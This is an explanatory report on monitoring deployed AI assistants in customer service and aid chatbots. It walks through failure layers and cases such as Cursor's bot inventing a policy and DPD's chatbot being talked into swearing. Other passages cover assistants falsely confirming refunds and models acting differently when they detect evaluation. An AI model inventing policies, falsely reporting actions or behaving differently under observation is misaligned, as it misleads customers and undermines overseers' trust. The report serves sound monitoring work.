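# Monitoring general-purpose AI models after they are built into products

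## How a general-purpose model becomes part of a product

A general-purpose language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to generate text. Companies can adapt it to many tasks without retraining it from scratch. They build such models into assistants that answer customers' questions about orders and bills. Aid organisations build them into services that tell refugees and other aid recipients where to register or what help they can get. Post-deployment monitoring is the measurement of these products once real people use them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines monitoring broadly, as "any type of measurement", continuous or not, from when a system is at least partly in operation.

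The single chat window a customer sees depends on several companies and half a dozen pieces of software, and a wrong answer can start in any of them.

### The chain from developer to affected person

The developer is the organisation that trains the model. A vendor builds a ready-made assistant on that model and sells it. The deployer offers the assistant to its own customers or clients. The user types the question, and an affected person bears the consequences of the answer, whether or not they asked the question. For example, if a father asks an aid organisation's assistant which papers a school requires, and his daughter misses a term because the answer is wrong, he is the user and she is an affected person.

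Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce is putting Claude at the centre of its products* that Salesforce, which sells business software, and Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, announced in August 2026 that Claude would be the default model in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI assistants. In this case, Anthropic is the developer and Salesforce is the vendor. A retailer that buys Agentforce is the deployer, and it does not need to deal with Anthropic at all.

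A company's role can change, and one company can hold several roles. Intercom, a vendor of customer service software, built the first version of its assistant Fin on OpenAI's technology and the second on Anthropic's Claude, according to Fortune (2024). By June 2026 the company had renamed itself Fin and the assistant, still under the same name, ran on the company's own model, Apex, as Salesforce (2026) noted when it agreed to buy the business for about $3.6 billion. OpenAI, a model developer, now also sells a support assistant called Presence and uses it on its own English-language phone line, which makes it developer, vendor and deployer.

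The deployer does not always choose the replacement model. Microsoft explained in 2025 that if an administrator switched off Anthropic's models in Copilot Studio, its tool for building assistants, any assistant that relied on them would automatically move to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Developers and vendors can also change a model without telling the deployer.

### One question through six layers

Suppose an online shop accepts returns for 30 days. A customer who bought a coat 37 days ago asks the shop's assistant, "can I still get a refund?", and the assistant wrongly says yes. There are six possible explanations for this error, including the one most people would settle on, that the model failed.

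The shop's staff write instructions for the model in ordinary language (be friendly, discuss only our products, follow these steps for a return), and the software places them ahead of the customer's message every time the model runs. OpenAI describes how businesses on the platform of Zendesk, another vendor, can define whole procedures this way, which the assistant uses to plan its steps. Suppose the staff wrote both "apply the returns policy" and "do whatever it takes to keep the customer". Approving a late return on day 37 would follow the second instruction but break the first. Vinay (2025) argues in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* that engineering teams often blame an unreliable model in such cases when the real cause is the unresolved conflict between instructions.

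Training did not teach the model this shop's current returns policy, so the software searches the shop's documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. Engineers call this step retrieval. In *Introducing Fin*, Intercom promised that Fin would answer only from the deployer's help centre, link to the source article, and reflect an edited article almost immediately. A mistake in an article reaches customers just as fast. In the coat's case, the search may have returned last winter's holiday policy, which allowed 60 days, and the model may have read that outdated page correctly.

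Next, the model generates the answer a fragment at a time. Each fragment is a likely continuation of everything before it, but a likely sentence can be false. Even with the right passage in its input, a model can state a grace period that no document mentions. This kind of invention is usually called a hallucination. Intercom's previous product, Resolution Bot, chose among answers that staff had prepared. Intercom said that Resolution Bot sometimes gave an irrelevant answer, whereas Fin might give an incorrect one. Customers can recognize an irrelevant answer, but they are much less likely to notice a fluent, confident error. Vinay argues that confident wording leads people to skip the checking they would otherwise do. In a long conversation, the earliest messages can also drop out of the text that the model receives, perhaps including the customer's remark that the coat was the older of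 two purchases.

The assistant uses a tool to look up the order date, which it needs to establish that 37 days have passed. The model outputs a structured request, and ordinary software runs it against the shop's order system and returns the result to the model as text. Other tools take actions, such as cancelling an order or sending money. Vinay lists calls to tools that do not exist and calls with invalid arguments, and treats separately cases where the call is correct but the tool fails because an interface has changed or a service is offline. People tend to mistake these tool failures for faults in the model's logic. In the shop example, the lookup may have returned the customer's latest order, a scarf from last week, instead of the one in question. Errors can also do more harm when the model has tools that take actions. In 2023 Intercom expected advanced customers to keep using its older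 software for queries that required an action, such as cancelling an order. Presence, on OpenAI's phone line, verifies callers and takes approved actions, so an error about a refund can now result in money being wrongly refunded.

Guardrails are separate checks that block or change what goes into the model or comes out of it. Some keep the conversation on topic, and some stop abuse or enforce a spending limit. Intercom conceded that users might get round its constraints, but thought this would take determined attempts. The mistaken refund promise for the coat can happen without any such attempt. The shop's guardrail screens for insults but has no check that compares a promised refund with the policy, so a polite sentence that breaks a business rule passes. Guardrails can also be too strict. A filter for violent content might block a refugee who has to describe an assault to ask about protection.

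The last layer is the handoff to a human, in which Fin passes on the questions it cannot answer. This catches only conversations with visible signs of difficulty. Fin's confident yes in the coat conversation gave no such sign, so no member of staff ever sees it. A handoff can also fail if it leads to a queue that nobody staffs at the weekend.

A single wrong yes is an error, but if the search returns the holiday policy to everyone who asks about a winter coat, the shop has a failure mode, a recurring way in which the product goes wrong. Vinay sorts fifteen failure modes into three groups (reasoning, input and context, system and operations) and concludes that they are failures of systems, not of models. This is slightly overstated, because by Vinay's own account the five reasoning failures, including hallucination, arise inside the model even when the prompt is correct. The list is also drawn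 from other researchers' papers, not from a count of live conversations, so it suggests where to look but doesn't show which failures a shop will see most often. The distinction between system and model failures still matters, because different people fix them. The shop can delete an old policy page the same day and a vendor can fix an order lookup, but a tendency to invent grace periods may have to wait for the model's developer.

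### How soon a new model reaches customers

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Fortune (2023) named three companies that would build it into their products: the payments company Stripe, the online lesson provider Khan Academy, and the language-learning company Duolingo. OpenAI's *Customer stories* also listed the bank Morgan Stanley and the government of Iceland, among others. Intercom announced Fin the same day, according to destinationCRM's *Intercom Launches Fin Customer Service Bot* (2023). Some of these products were not yet widely available. Intercom had tested Fin only internally and planned a limited beta, and OpenAI described Khan Academy's use as a limited pilot.

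By 2026, at least some products were adding new models on the day of their release. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, and the top version became available that day in GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers (IDM, *OpenAI Wins Back the Copilot Default*). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). Microsoft began offering it the same day, through a limited access programme, to customers of Foundry, its platform for building on AI models (Sweetman and Moneypenny, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*).

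On 23 November, less than twelve weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI published *Richpanel helps companies automate 50% of support in 30 days*. It describes how Richpanel, a customer support vendor, uses Astra and a sibling model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to give its assistants tools and procedures. Richpanel uses a third model, GPT-6 Luna, for the conversations themselves, so a shop that reads an excellent test result for Astra learns little about the model that will talk to its customers.

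When Zendesk adopted OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it claimed that its benchmarking allowed it to test and roll out a model "in under 24 hours". Its list of checks is sensible: accuracy against the help centre, the share of issues resolved without staff, faithful execution of procedures, response time, and safety. Zendesk says it also keeps watching live measurements after rollout. This is necessary because a vendor can rerun a large stored set of questions in a day, but can't find out that a customer will write again in three weeks because a promised refund never arrived.

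### What tests before release miss

More time for testing would help, but Rao and colleagues give reasons why even the most extensive testing misses some problems. One is that the same input can produce different outputs. Most products select each next fragment of text partly at random from the likely options, so the same question can get a right answer once and a wrong one later, even if nothing has changed. Vinay cites research in which repeated runs of multi-step reasoning tasks diverged by more than 20 to 30%.

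A test can easily miss an error that occurs only occasionally. Suppose the assistant wrongly answers yes to the coat question at random, on average once in every 200 attempts. A tester who asks the question 20 times has a chance of 1 − (199/200)²⁰, or about 10%, of seeing the error at least once. If 10,000 customers then ask it, about 50 get the wrong answer.

Real questions also differ from test questions. Intercom planned to let a business import its help centre and try Fin by hand before customers used it. This is a good way to test the documents but a weaker test of how Fin handles customers' questions, because the tester knows the business's vocabulary and asks about things the help centre covers. Real users misspell words, switch languages halfway through, put three questions in one message and don't say which order they are asking about. Vinay notes that small changes in the wording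 or order of the input can markedly alter a model's output, even when the meaning stays the same. When a question is ambiguous, a model may assume one interpretation without asking the user which they meant.

Drift is a change over time in users' questions, the correct answers or the model's behaviour. If the shop cuts its returns window from 30 days to 14 after testing the assistant, the assistant can still pass the same test by giving an answer that is now wrong. An aid organisation faces the same problem when a registration office moves or a border rule suddenly changes.

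Another reason is that models may behave differently in tests than in real use. Rao and colleagues cite work in which models detected that they were being evaluated, and add that some AI systems do seem to behave differently when monitored. This evidence is thinner than the evidence for varying outputs, and none of it comes from refund assistants. It is still a reason not to rely only on tidy questions that no customer would write, since a model may recognise them as a test and respond differently.

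### An immature field

NIST AI 800-4, published by Rao and colleagues in March 2026, broadly surveys how organisations monitor AI systems in use. It comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The center held three workshops in April and May 2025, which drew about 200 outside experts as well as specialists from more than ten federal agencies, and its staff reviewed 87 papers. They sorted the participants' comments and the papers' contents into six categories of monitoring. The right-hand column below shows how each category applies to the imaginary shop.

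| Category | What it measures | For the refund question |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system continues to work as intended | Share of answers that match the returns policy |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure | Outages and delays in the order lookup |
| Human factors | Quality and transparency of people's dealings with the system | Whether customers understand the answer and can question it |
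| Security | Vulnerability to attack and misuse | Attempts to talk the assistant into an unauthorised refund |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Whether the answer respects consumer law |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects | Whether some groups of customers lose refunds more often than others |

Their main finding is that best practices, validated methods and even common terms are "nascent". One participant complained that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." For example, Rao and colleagues cite one paper that finds the term "AI incident" poorly defined and another that finds each incident database applies its own criteria. Here, an incident is an event in which an AI product caused harm, and a near miss is one in which it could have. If the customer posts the coat back at her own expense and the shop refuses to reimburse her, that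 is a small incident. If a clerk notices the promise in time, it is a near miss.

The study catalogues what practitioners find difficult. It does not measure how often products fail, and the literature it covers ends in June 2025, before any of the 2026 models above were released. It is still a useful overview, and three of its categories matter most for assistants that give information to customers or aid recipients.

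Functionality is the obvious thing to monitor, since the product's purpose is to give correct answers. Practitioners mostly know what they want to measure but lack the means. Counting wrong answers requires ground truth, the correct verdict on each conversation, and Rao and colleagues report that after deployment such verdicts are often late, expensive or missing.

Human factors determine whether a correct answer is useful. They took up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the published papers, which Rao and colleagues read as a sign that researchers may be neglecting them. Asking users is not enough to find out whether an answer helped. Participants warned that people ignore pop-up surveys, or that only unhappy users reply. An aid recipient may also not know that they can report a bad answer.

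Knowing what to check for compliance is more often difficult than knowing how to check it, because rules keep changing and differ from place to place. For example, a shop that sells in several countries may owe a customer a refund for a coat in one country but not in another, even if the circumstances are otherwise identical.

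## How customer service assistants work and fail

A customer service assistant can answer questions and look up orders. If the deployer allows it, the assistant can also cancel a subscription, refund a payment or issue a discount code for a late parcel. Employees do the rest. PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) describes how the cosmetics company L'Oréal divides this work. Shoppers at two of its brands, YSL Beauty and Kiehl's, can use the AI tools to track orders and get answers. Human advisers still issue discount codes, but they now type a prompt instead of clicking through about 15 screens in 10 minutes. The 64% in the title is the fall in handling time per case, which does not measure whether the answers were correct.

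Members of Comms Council UK, a telecoms trade body, report using AI from the choice of a product through to complaint handling, though less often for renewals and cancellations. Many older chatbots are rule-based rather than built on general-purpose models. They match the customer's words to an answer that staff wrote in advance. *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI* is an account of a panel in Parliament, published by the DRCF, a forum of British regulators. It reports that many telecoms providers already use rule-based chatbots and are now exploring generative AI. A count of all chatbots will therefore overestimate the number of assistants built on language models.

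### How widely companies and customers use them

The best official figures come from a US Census Bureau survey that about 117,000 businesses answered, which Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. Weighting firms by employment raises the share to 32%, because larger firms use AI more. The most common functions among adopters were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). If the survey treats customer service as a separate function, at most 41% of adopters, or about 7% of all firms, use AI for it. The share of customers who meet an assistant could be much higher, because large firms have more customers. Only about one in ten businesses responded to the survey, which is another reason to treat these figures as approximate.

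In February and March 2026, Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, asked 3,566 customers how they had dealt with service problems. They were about three times as likely to have used an outside tool, such as ChatGPT, as the company's own chatbot, and use of company chatbots had not changed significantly since 2022. Of the customers who use generative AI, 58% had used it to complete a task for them. That figure combines company assistants and outside tools, so it doesn't show how often a shop's own assistant issues refunds or cancels orders. The shift to outside tools also makes errors harder for a shop to detect, because it has no record of the conversation if ChatGPT gives a customer a wrong answer about its returns policy.

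### Invented policies

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes one case in unusual detail. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to find a bereavement fare from Vancouver to Toronto. The website's chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to another page on the site, which ruled out claims after travel.

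Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer, bought flights in both directions and applied for the reduced fare on 17 November. On 5 February 2023 Moffatt sent Air Canada a screenshot of the chat. Three days later an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the company had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot, but Air Canada still did not pay the refund.

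Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, replied that the chatbot was part of the website, that the company was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers had no reason to know which parts to trust. On 14 February 2024, Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay the customer, Moffatt, 812.02 Canadian dollars ($650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees). Some news reports give the payment as $880, which is the amount Moffatt claimed.

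The evidence does not establish that this case involved hallucination, though people often cite it as an example. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used, and the law firm McMillan points out in *A Word of Caution* that it may not have used AI at all. The chat took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month. If the chatbot was rule-based, an employee probably wrote the wrong answer or failed to update it. If it ran on a language model, the model may have produced a wrong answer from a correct page. In either case, Air Canada could have found the contradiction by asking the chatbot about each fare rule and comparing its answers with the website.

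The evidence of invention is better for Cursor, a programming assistant made by Anysphere. In April 2025 Cursor users found that switching devices logged them out. One of them wrote to customer support and received an email from "Sam" that said "Cursor is designed to work with one device per subscription", as quoted by eWeek. There was no such policy, and Sam was an AI bot. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that the user's posts on Reddit and Hacker News spread quickly among programmers and that some customers cancelled. According to dev.ua, a Cursor representative corrected the bot on Reddit three hours after the first post there. Michael Truell, a cofounder, then apologised and said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out.

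Cursor did not publish a technical explanation, but the error probably occurred when the model generated the answer, because retrieval can't fetch a policy that nobody has written. Retrieval may have found nothing relevant, since a new bug is unlikely to appear in the help pages, and the model then supplied a plausible reason for the logouts. The handoff failed too, because a question about an undocumented bug should have gone to an employee. The invented policy could also have hidden the bug from Cursor's engineers, since customers who believed the logouts were intentional had no reason to keep reporting them.

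### Steering the assistant off its task

In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, tried to trace a missing parcel through the chatbot of the delivery company DPD. It could not find the parcel, pass him to a human or give him a call centre number, as he explained in Zeus News' *DPD customer service chatbot swears and calls company 'worst delivery firm'* (2024). He then tested what else it would do. *AI chatbot calls itself 'useless,' writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that it told a joke, wrote a poem about a useless chatbot named DPD, and swore when he asked it to, after first replying that it was not allowed to.

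Beauchamp posted the conversation on 18 January. DPD blamed an error after a system update the previous day and immediately disabled the AI part of the chatbot. By Monday 22 January it seemed to be back online.

Three layers failed in this conversation. The handoff failed first, when the chatbot could not pass Beauchamp to an employee. The model then followed his requests over DPD's instructions, and no guardrail blocked its replies, although a simple list of forbidden words would have caught the swearing. DPD said it had used AI in its chat for years, so if its explanation is right, the update removed or weakened protections that had worked until then. DPD did not disclose what the update changed. It would probably have found the problem before a customer did if it had tested the chatbot with a short set of rude and irrelevant requests after every update.

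The OECD's *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, treats damage to DPD's reputation as the harm. Beauchamp's own complaint was that he still didn't have his parcel. The same weakness can also cost a deployer money, because a customer who can talk an assistant into swearing may be able to talk it into an unauthorised refund if it can issue refunds.

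### No route to a human

In March 2026 Resolver, a British complaints service, published *Artificial Incompetence*, a collection of consumers' stories about automated customer service. People described getting stuck in loops, being passed between automated menus and getting no meaningful human help, sometimes when the matter was urgent. Resolver had asked for such stories, so they can't show how common the problem is. Some may concern telephone menus or rule-based chatbots rather than general-purpose AI models.

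Customers care about being able to reach a person. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers and found that 87% considered it essential for companies that use generative AI to offer a human agent. Customers who were unwilling to deal with AI most often named the ability to switch to a human as something that might change their minds. The consumer organisation Which? has asked Ofcom, the British telecoms regulator, to make sure chatbots clearly tell customers how to reach a person.

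A deployer can easily mistake this failure for success. Many companies want to know what share of conversations the assistant resolves without staff. The simplest measure counts every conversation that ends without a handoff, but this includes customers who gave up. Suppose an assistant hands off 300 of 1,000 conversations, so the deployer records a resolution rate of 70%. If 100 of the other 700 customers gave up, the assistant resolved at most 60%. Making the handoff harder to find would raise the recorded rate further. To correct for this, the deployer can check how many customers telephone, email or start another chat about the same problem within a few days.

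### False confirmations and exposed data

An assistant can also tell a customer that it has done something when it has not. Suppose the online shop agrees to refund a coat, but the assistant's request to the payment system times out. The model still has to reply, and "Your refund is on its way" is a likely sentence at this point in the conversation, so the model may write it even though no refund has been issued. It may also write it without having sent a request at all.

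The customer has no reason to doubt the message until the money fails to arrive, perhaps two weeks later. The customer will then probably complain about a late payment, and the shop may never connect the complaint to the assistant. This makes the failure hard to see from outside, but the shop can find it quite easily. Its payment system records every refund, so software can look for a matching payment whenever the assistant confirms a refund. Unlike the check for an invented policy, this doesn't require anyone to judge whether an answer is correct. The shop can also prevent most false confirmations by having ordinary software write the message, and only after the payment system reports success.

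The same tools can expose customer data. If the order lookup accepts any order number the model gives it, one wrong digit can bring up a stranger's name and address. The order system itself has to check that the order belongs to the logged-in account, and refuse the request if it doesn't. Telling the model to discuss only the customer's own orders is not enough, because users can sometimes talk a model out of its instructions, as Beauchamp did with DPD's chatbot. Retrieval can also expose customer data. If a deployer adds old support conversations to the assistant's documents without first removing names and addresses, the model may repeat those details to other customers.

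When an assistant shows a user someone else's address, that person can't see the conversation, and the user may not report it. Complaints are therefore a poor way to detect exposed data. A log that records which account requested which order would let the deployer find every mismatch.

### Staff cuts that companies reversed

An assistant can work as designed and still make the service worse if the deployer relies on it too much. Budgets push companies toward such overreliance. Gartner (2026) surveyed 199 customer service leaders in April and May and found that their spending on AI rose by 38% while their overall budgets grew by 2%. In a separate Gartner survey, service leaders had put a median of 12% of their 2025 budget into AI. If both figures applied to one department, its spending on everything else, including staff, would have to fall by about 3%. Gartner (2026) also reported that 31%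 of service leaders had made AI-driven layoffs of frontline staff or planned to do so by the end of March 2027. Only 24% could show positive financial returns across their uses of AI.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known example of a company that turned to AI for customer service and then went back to hiring people. In 2024 it announced that its assistant, built on OpenAI's technology, did the work of 700 human agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that the company was recruiting so that customers could always reach a human.

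The reversal was smaller than the headlines suggested. Klarna had hired two freelance agents by then, and a spokesperson told Ivanova that the company was "very much still AI-first". Siemiatkowski soon clarified his remarks, according to March (2025) in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*. In November he told investors that the assistant now did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million (CX Dive, 2025). These figures come from Klarna and measure how much work the assistant does, which was not the problem he had described in May.

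It is also unclear what customers disliked about the assistant. A security executive whom Goldman quotes blamed complaints about hallucinations. But Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested it in 2024, praised it for not hallucinating. He found that it recited the company's documents and quickly passed him to a human, and he called it "basically" a filter in front of customer support. If his experience was typical, the model and the handoff both worked, and the weakness was a shortage of good human support.

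The Commonwealth Bank of Australia is a clearer example of a deployer misled by a measurement. In July 2025 the bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles. It planned to replace 45 of them with a voice bot that sorts incoming calls on its customer inquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank claimed that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*.

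The Finance Sector Union wrote in *WIN* that calls were instead increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. On 21 August, Crozier (2025) reported in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* that the bank would keep the 45 roles. The bank told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that it had apologised to the employees.

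The union called the bank's claim about falling calls a lie, but both sides could have been right about the numbers. If the bot handles 2,000 calls a week and customers make 3,000 more calls than before, staff have 1,000 more calls to answer than before. The bot's statistics would cover only the 2,000. According to the union, management admitted it hadn't properly considered that the rise in calls would last for months. To decide how many employees it needed, the bank had to measure how many calls still reached staff and how long callers waited.

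### Who noticed first

Customers revealed the failure in three of these five cases. The public accounts mention no earlier alarm from the deployers' own monitoring.

| Deployer | Who raised the problem | Time until the deployer admitted it or acted | What the deployer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | A customer | 89 days after the chat | Promised to update the chatbot, but contested the refund |
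| Cursor | Users | About 3 hours after the Reddit post | Corrected the answer and apologised |
| DPD | A customer | No more than 2 days after his post | Disabled the AI part of the chatbot |
| Klarna | Not publicly known | More than a year after it publicised the assistant's results | Recruited some human agents |
| Commonwealth Bank | Staff and their union | About 3 weeks after it put the roles under review | Kept the 45 roles and apologised |

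The times are not directly comparable because they start from different events. Cursor's three hours, for example, are counted from a public post, and nobody outside the company knows how many customers had already received the same answer by email. The Commonwealth Bank's employees were also insiders, although the warning came from them and not from the figures management used.

The cases don't show whether outsiders usually find failures before deployers do, because a failure that a company catches itself rarely becomes public. The company fixes the answer and has little reason to announce that it was wrong, whereas a customer who catches a failure may take it to Reddit, a newspaper or a tribunal.

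A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose assistants fail 1,000 times, and monitoring catches 900 of the failures before any outsider notices. Companies publish 1% of those, or 9 cases. Outsiders notice the other 100 first, and 30% of those become public, or 30 cases. Outsiders then account for 30 of the 39 public cases, or 77%, even though monitoring caught 90% of the failures. If monitoring had caught only 10%, outsiders would account for more than 99% of public cases at the same publication rates. Five cases are far too few to tell these two situations apart, even if they had been chosen at random.

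Press coverage and lawsuits further limit which failures become public. Journalists are more likely to report on a chatbot that writes an insulting poem about its owner than on one that gives the wrong delivery date. Moffatt pursued a claim of $880 for well over a year, which most customers would not do. Failures that neither customers nor deployers notice never enter the public record, and false confirmations and exposed data are especially likely to go unnoticed. The public cases show what can go wrong, and a deployer can turn each into a test, but they don't show how often assistants fail or how good the average deployer's monitoring is.

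A small number of complaints is just as hard to interpret. Comms Council UK, whose members would have to follow any new rules, reports that Ofcom had not yet seen many complaints about chatbots and hallucinations. Such failures may be rare, or most telecoms chatbots may still be rule-based. Customers who get a wrong answer about their contract may also complain about the bill that follows rather than about the chatbot. In *Exploring what impact the adoption of AI could have on the experience* (September 2026), Ofcom judged that its current rules gave companies enough certainty for now and promised to act quickly if evidence of harm emerged. Complaints can supply that evidence only if someone asks customers who dispute a bill whether a chatbot had told them something different.

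## How aid organisations use and watch their chatbots

Aid organisations build their chatbots on the same models as shops do, and sometimes on the same vendors' software, but their users have more to lose and fewer ways to complain. Jake Moffatt could take Air Canada to a tribunal over its chatbot's wrong answer about a fare. An asylum seeker who misses an appeal deadline because a chatbot gave the wrong date may lose the whole case, which a small-claims payment can't make up for.

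### Why they use chatbots, and what a failure costs

Aid organisations use chatbots mainly because needs have outgrown budgets. Alternatives Humanitaires' *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model* (2026) calls AI "the technology of humanitarian austerity". The Star's *AI could help scale humanitarian responses* (2024) puts the number of forcibly displaced people at more than 117 million. The International Rescue Committee (IRC), a large aid organisation, wanted to reach half of them within three years. Its pilot chatbots in El Salvador, Kenya, Greece and Italy answered in 11 languages and combined models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with Zendesk's customer service software.

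Not every humanitarian chatbot uses a general-purpose model. Clara, the American Red Cross's chatbot, follows decision trees connected to the organisation's databases, according to Alternatives Humanitaires (2026). A chatbot of this kind can't make up a shelter that doesn't exist, but it can answer only the questions its designers anticipated.

Staff have adopted AI faster than their employers have made rules for it. CGIAR's *Can AI Actually Understand Independent Evidence?* cites a 2025 survey of more than 2,500 humanitarian practitioners, in which 70% used AI daily or weekly while four in five organisations had no AI policy. Those figures cover any use at work, such as drafting reports, not only chatbots for aid recipients. *Reinventing humanitarian aid procurement for the age of AI* (Coppi, 2026) concludes from 70 interviews that AI mostly enters aid organisations through updates and add-ons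 to software they already own. An organisation can therefore become a deployer without deciding to, in which case it has probably not asked anyone to monitor the new function.

Failures do more harm in this setting partly because users often have nothing to compare an answer with. A shopper can look up the returns policy, but someone who has just crossed a border may not know which office handles registration or be able to read its website. Complaining is also harder, because recipients may not know who runs the chatbot or may worry that a complaint will affect their aid. Some dangerous answers also look harmless. Pakzad and Nissani, in *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, give the example of a chatbot that tells a political asylum seeker to contact their home country's embassy. That is ordinary advice for a tourist who has lost a passport, but it could expose the asylum seeker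 to arrest or deportation.

The Engine Room (2023) studied humanitarian chatbots for the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation and found little information on how the chatbots had fared as a group. More has come out since, mostly organisations' accounts of their own projects.

### Signpost and the bot that gave orders

The International Rescue Committee (IRC) and another aid organisation, Mercy Corps, launched Signpost in 2015 to give people in crises reliable local information online. Staff called moderators answer individual questions. The IRC says Signpost has served more than 20 million people. It says the moderators' replies made the most difference but were hard to provide at scale, which is why it tried AI.

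Signpost AI's *A Non-Technical Explainer* follows a question from Abbas, an imaginary man in Baghdad who asks how to get a passport. The software retrieves passages from a collection of nearly 30,000 Signpost articles, and the model receives them along with 166 written rules. Under one rule, the model must say it doesn't know the answer if the articles don't contain it. A second, smaller program then checks the model's draft answer against 58 more rules and rewrites the draft if it breaks any of them.

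Signpost AI calls language models "black boxes" whose outputs it can't blindly trust, so these checks matter. Its published examples mostly concern values, such as respecting cultural differences and alerting a human when a user mentions self-harm. None compares the facts in the answer with the article. One is an instruction to "never fabricate fake sources unless specifically instructed to", and that exception is odd for a service for refugees.

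In early pilots, the chatbot's answers met Signpost's quality standards about 75% of the time, and staff productivity rose by nearly 70%. Moderators had to review each answer before sending it. At a 75% pass rate, 250 of every 1,000 answers would fall short. If moderators caught 90% of those, 25 would still reach users, compared with 250 if the chatbot replied directly.

The gain in productivity leaves moderators less time for this check. A moderator who used to answer 10 questions an hour, at six minutes each, would now answer 17, at about three and a half minutes each. In that time they have to read the question, check the draft and, about one time in four, repair it. The IRC does not report how many poor answers moderators missed, which is the figure that would best show whether the review worked.

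Signpost AI rejected the definition of quality used in research on commercial chatbots because it was based on business efficiency and the satisfaction of paying customers. Its staff started instead with three dimensions based on the moderators' handbook. An answer should take account of trauma, address the particular person's most urgent need in simple language, and do no harm, which includes keeping information confidential and passing serious cases to an expert.

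Protection officers, the staff responsible for clients' safety and rights, then noticed that the bots were using "directive language", meaning that they told people what to do in an authoritative tone. None of the three existing dimensions covered this, so Signpost AI added a fourth, managing expectations. It requires the bot to admit its limits, promise nothing on behalf of other organisations and avoid giving orders. For example, the bot should say that contacting an organisation "would be a good first step", not that the user must go there.

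A retailer would probably never have listed direct instructions as a failure mode, since "Return the coat in its original packaging" is a perfectly good one. But telling a woman without residence papers to "go to the police and report him" could put her in danger, even if the address of the police station is correct. A test that checked only facts would pass that answer. The protection officers noticed the pattern because they read actual outputs and knew how people in danger respond to instructions. After the officers named the pattern, reviewers could count how often it occurred.

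A weakness of the same framework is that it doesn't score accuracy separately. Signpost AI considered making accuracy its own dimension, but decided that the four it had chosen covered some of the other candidates. An answer with the wrong office address could score well on most of the four if it was kind, clear and modest. The 75% figure also doesn't show how many failures were factual errors and how many were problems of tone.

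Later pilots ran in eight countries, according to the IRC, and in some of them the AI dealt with users directly. *International Rescue Committee (IRC)*, a project page from the funder data.org, names six pilot countries but reports 11 countries reached and 9,202 people served. The totals may differ because they come from different dates. The page also reports that the service was running 99% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure whether its answers were right. Neither account gives a new quality rate to compare with the early 75%.

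In 2025, Signpost planned to score a share of enquiries automatically and cut the time humans spend on evaluation by 80%. Such a tool needs checking against real users' judgments. Girl Effect, a charity that also runs a chatbot, could not review every reply by hand, but ICTworks reports that standard metrics rated some answers as relevant that its users found irrelevant. Signpost also planned to track how often the bot's search of its articles returned nothing. This measure is easy to collect because software can count empty results without knowing the right answer, and each one points to an article that someone needs to write. It misses cases where the search finds the wrong article.

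### The right passage for the wrong person

The Refugee Solidarity Network, a small non-profit in New York, ran into that problem with a prototype it built between October 2023 and January 2024 using $2,000 of Amazon computing credits. Cole's *Navigating Humanitarian AI* describes how the prototype retrieved passages from more than 120 questions and answers about asylum in Turkey, which the network and its Turkish partner had written and translated. The researchers tried it in eight languages with questions they had made up, so no refugee depended on its answers.

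The bot often did well on questions that resembled the stored ones. But when a researcher asked what to do after a rejected asylum application, it replied that the person must appeal to the administrative court within fifteen days. It had taken this answer from a page for people in administrative detention, which the question did not mention. Cole calls the answer factually correct but out of context. An asylum seeker who is not in detention could easily take the fifteen days as their own deadline, or think the detention procedure applies to them.

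This failure would get past a guardrail that only compares an answer with its source, because the source does contain the deadline. A human adviser would first have asked whether the person was in detention. To catch the error, a reviewer needs to read the question, the passage and the answer together and know that Turkish law treats the two groups differently.

Elrha's *AI-powered knowledge Chatbot (Norwegian Refugee Council)* (2025) describes a prototype chatbot that the Council built for employees who wanted a faster way to find internal policies, such as the rules on cash assistance. The team built it in three months on one of Meta's Llama models, which it hosts in its own cloud to keep control of the data. In early tests, the chatbot sometimes merged two documents on different subjects into one slightly wrong answer, or risked citing an outdated version of a policy.

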